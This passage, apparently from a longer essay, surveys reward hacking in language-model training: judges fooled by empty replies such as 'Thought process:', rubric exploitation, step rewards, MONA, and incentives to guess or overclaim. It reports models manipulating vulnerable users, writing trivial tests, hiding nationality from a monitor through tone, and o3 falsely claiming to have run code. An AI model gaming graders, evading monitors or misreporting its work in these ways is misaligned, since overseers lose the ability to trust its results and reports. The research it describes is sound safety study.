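Later evidence supports this. In "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. It attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations.

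### Judges that accept a colon

A language model can mark answers much faster than people can. The job often looks easy, because the judge is given the question, the correct answer and the answer to be marked, and only has to decide whether the two answers agree. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and replied only with openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking correct.

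The researchers then tried ten empty replies, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges. On one set of general questions, "Thought process:" passed 67 percent of the time with Qwen2.5-72B, 29 percent with GPT-4o, 3 percent with OpenAI's o1 and 0.5 percent with Claude 4. A much smaller Qwen judge accepted it only 12 percent of the time. One possible reason is that a strong judge works out the answer itself, then compares that answer with the reference instead of the model's reply. That would also explain why leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped considerably. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help and sometimes made the problem worse.

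A model that gives the same empty reply to every question earns an average reward equal to the judge's acceptance rate for that reply. Switching to the empty reply therefore raises a model's reward only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's honest answers. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, "Solution" passed about 69 percent of the time, so switching to it would help a model whose honest answers passed 40 percent of the time but hurt one that already passed 80 percent. The same threshold applies in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, who point out that it rises as a model improves, so an error can spread early in training and shrink later, provided it hasn't already taken over.

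Zhao and colleagues fixed the fault by retraining judges on 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and the label "wrong". The new judges accepted almost none of the empty replies, and one of them agreed with human markers about as well as the best existing judge. This shows that developers can fix a known fault with little effort, but this one was unusually obvious, since anyone who read the replies could see that they contained no answer.

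### Rubrics

For open-ended questions there is no reference answer to compare, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular question. If the criteria have positive weights $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge thinks an answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a patient with kidney disease asks about taking ibuprofen. The rubric gives 5 points for mentioning the risk to the kidneys, 3 for suggesting an alternative and 2 for advising a call to the doctor. An answer that mentions the risk and advises the call gets 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. Adding a false maximum dose wouldn't change the score, because no criterion covers that.

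A rubric can therefore fail in two ways, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. A panel of three leading models applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts were not used in the reward.

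Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, and worked out what share of that credit the whole panel rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit for a criterion in only about 10 percent of its medical judgements. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

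Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the right claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, so using a better judge makes them less frequent but doesn't change which kinds occur.

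A better judge did not help with criteria that the rubric lacked. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 86 percent of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78 percent without it. Training had made answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, and about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 percent rewarded correctness or the absence of faults.

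This is the same problem as the sorting specification that omitted the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input, except that here nobody can write the missing condition exactly. The evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, models made the judgements, and the link between the rubrics' weights and the decline in quality is only a correlation.

They also found a warning sign that takes little compute. It measures how likely the model is to write a rubric-guided answer when it is not given the rubric. Under both weak judges, this likelihood stopped rising partway through training, close to the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer can use this measure to decide when to stop training. But it tracks the panel's use of the same rubric, so it does not protect against failures on criteria that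 the rubric leaves out.

Other researchers are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which makes any one criterion harder to exploit but cannot supply a missing one. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge to see exactly when a model starts to exploit them.

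### Rewarding the steps

All the rewards discussed so far depend on the final answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and a program that checks only the answer gives full marks. Process-based feedback judges each step and would reject crossing out the sixes.

An early study on mathematics supported process-based feedback. In "Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback" (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers got about as many answers right as models trained on reasoning steps. But to get the reasoning right as well, the models needed feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it. The best method reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4 percent, from 14 percent in the best earlier work.

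Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels of individual solution steps for "Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023). They used reward models to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the one trained on final answers.

Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to select solutions, so they did not test how reliable it remained when a model was trained against it. DeepSeek tried process reward models for its R1 model and reported in January 2025 that they led to reward hacking and that it was hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. It trained R1's reasoning mainly on final answers that a program could check. Labelling steps still requires a reliable judge, which has to answer smaller questions but many more of them.

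### Approval one step at a time

Rewarding steps also leaves a model free to take an early step that makes later ones easier to cheat on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive to do this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step $t$ gets credit for all the rewards that follow it:

$$r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T.$$

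Under MONA it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval:

$$r^{I}_t+r^{A}_t.$$

The overseer's approval reflects how useful they expect the action to be later, and they must give it without waiting to see the outcome.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An automatic judge gives 0.9 to any valid set of tests. The program later scores 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours trivial tests, which total 1.9, over thorough ones, which total 1.5. MONA counts only the judge's score when it rewards the test-writing step. Both kinds of test get 0.9, so the model has no incentive to make its tests easier. If the overseer also approves of thoroughness, MONA favours thorough tests.

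Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same expected answer, which made them easy to pass. It earned a high reward but did badly on good tests it had never seen. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs, although both kinds of training used the same scores. When a model writes its own specifications, MONA offers a way to stop the later proof or test result from rewarding a weak one.

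In the second experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor rarely detected this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

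The third was a simple grid game in which a model could block a camera and collect a reward twice. Heath (2026) checked the published data and reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the model cheated in 91.5 percent of games with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. A model can still write a program that stores the expected answers, and it still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good. The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the hidden signalling returned. Developers who use MONA therefore can't reward earlier steps using a program's check of the final result, and such checks are the main advantage of checkable tasks.

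MONA limits a model's capability because the model won't learn plans whose value the overseer cannot foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake. MONA would probably not have taught it that move. Go has an exact rule for who wins, so MONA would have reduced AlphaGo's skill without preventing any cheating. When the final check is poor, as in the experiment with tests, some of the reward that a model loses under MONA is not worth having.

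Nobody has measured how much performance a large modern model would lose under MONA. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera game with one that had learned from examples. The best such run showed no cheating, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9 percent of games, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer. That run was far shorter than the original ones, so the gap may mostly reflect too little training. The lack of cheating may also reflect the low success rate, since a model that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advise against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

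### The options side by side

| Feedback | What a model can exploit | How people notice | How much optimization it bears | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker with a full specification | Faults in the checker or the rest of the trusted base | A second checker disagrees | A great deal, until a model finds a fault | Writing the specification, where one is possible at all |
| Ordinary tests | Untested cases, access to the test files | Hidden tests, impossible tasks | Little, if one trick works on every task | Writing and repairing good tests |
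| Human approval | Haste, flattery, unreadable work | Slower review by experts | Little in the experiments above | People's time |
| Model judge, with or without a rubric | Careless grading, missing criteria | Stronger judges, judges without the rubric | More with a strong judge, but quality can still fall | Computing power, writing rubrics |
| Feedback on steps | Steps that look right, early steps that help later cheating | Experts reread the steps | Uncertain | Labels for every step |
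| MONA | Cheating in one step, persuading the overseer | Same as for whoever gives the approval | More than the same scores under ordinary training, in small tests | Good plans that the overseer can't foresee |

The table compares the options' weaknesses but does not rank the options, because no published experiment seems to have tested all of them on equally capable models. The closest experiments compare two at a time. Wen and colleagues compared approval with true correctness, and Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training. The options can also be combined. In the experiment on access rules, for instance, a verifier that used a language model only to read the answer did little harm.

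A fairer comparison would use programming tasks with thorough hidden tests. Researchers could train copies of one model, each with a different kind of feedback (weak tests, human approval, a rubric or approved steps), and stop training each copy when it reached a set score on the hidden tests. They could then compare how often each copy misleads people about its failures. Some copies might never reach that score, and the shortfall would measure how much performance is lost with that kind of feedback.

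### Honesty on work that nobody can check

Developers train models on checkable tasks and then sell them for many uncheckable ones. Learning to cheat on code can make a model dishonest elsewhere, as Jose and Stastny confirmed. Training on their repaired tasks left the model no worse, but that is not evidence that honest work on code makes a model more candid about, say, a literature review.

"School of Reward Hacks" (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, comes closer to soft tasks. They trained models to imitate about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a grader on short tasks, including writing poems. The models went on to game graders in new settings and, when given a choice, preferred less knowledgeable graders. Because the models imitated deliberate examples, the study shows that the habit can spread from one task to another, but not how often reinforcement learning produces it.

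A more ordinary kind of dishonesty is for a model to overstate what it has done. Checkable rewards can encourage this even when the verifier makes no mistakes. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Adam Kalai and colleagues make this argument in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025). The remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs $c$ and an admission of ignorance costs nothing, guessing pays only when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

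$$p-(1-p)c>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=3$, the model gains on average by answering only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. A program can score an answer to an arithmetic problem this way, but not a market forecast whose outcome is unknown.

The research group Transluce reported behaviour of this kind in "Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model" (2025). OpenAI's o3, which reinforcement learning had trained to reason, often claimed to have run code on a computer it did not have, and defended the claim when users questioned it. Transluce found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its earlier GPT models. The group suggested that rewarding correct final answers might be one cause. Transluce had no access to the training, and the two groups of models differed in many other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

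OpenAI's GPT-5 shows that a reasoning model does not have to behave this way. When researchers removed the images from questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 87 percent of the time and GPT-5 9 percent. In a sample of real conversations, OpenAI's monitor flagged deception in 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. According to the GPT-5 system card (2025), OpenAI included partly or wholly impossible tasks in training and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do them.

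OpenAI knew which tasks were impossible, so this training also relied on a check, though of the model's report on its work rather than the work itself. The missing-image test is checkable too, but the monitor that flagged deception in conversations can make mistakes. It is much harder to measure whether the model is as honest in a long research report, because nobody knows which claims are true, which is also why nobody could train for that honesty directly.
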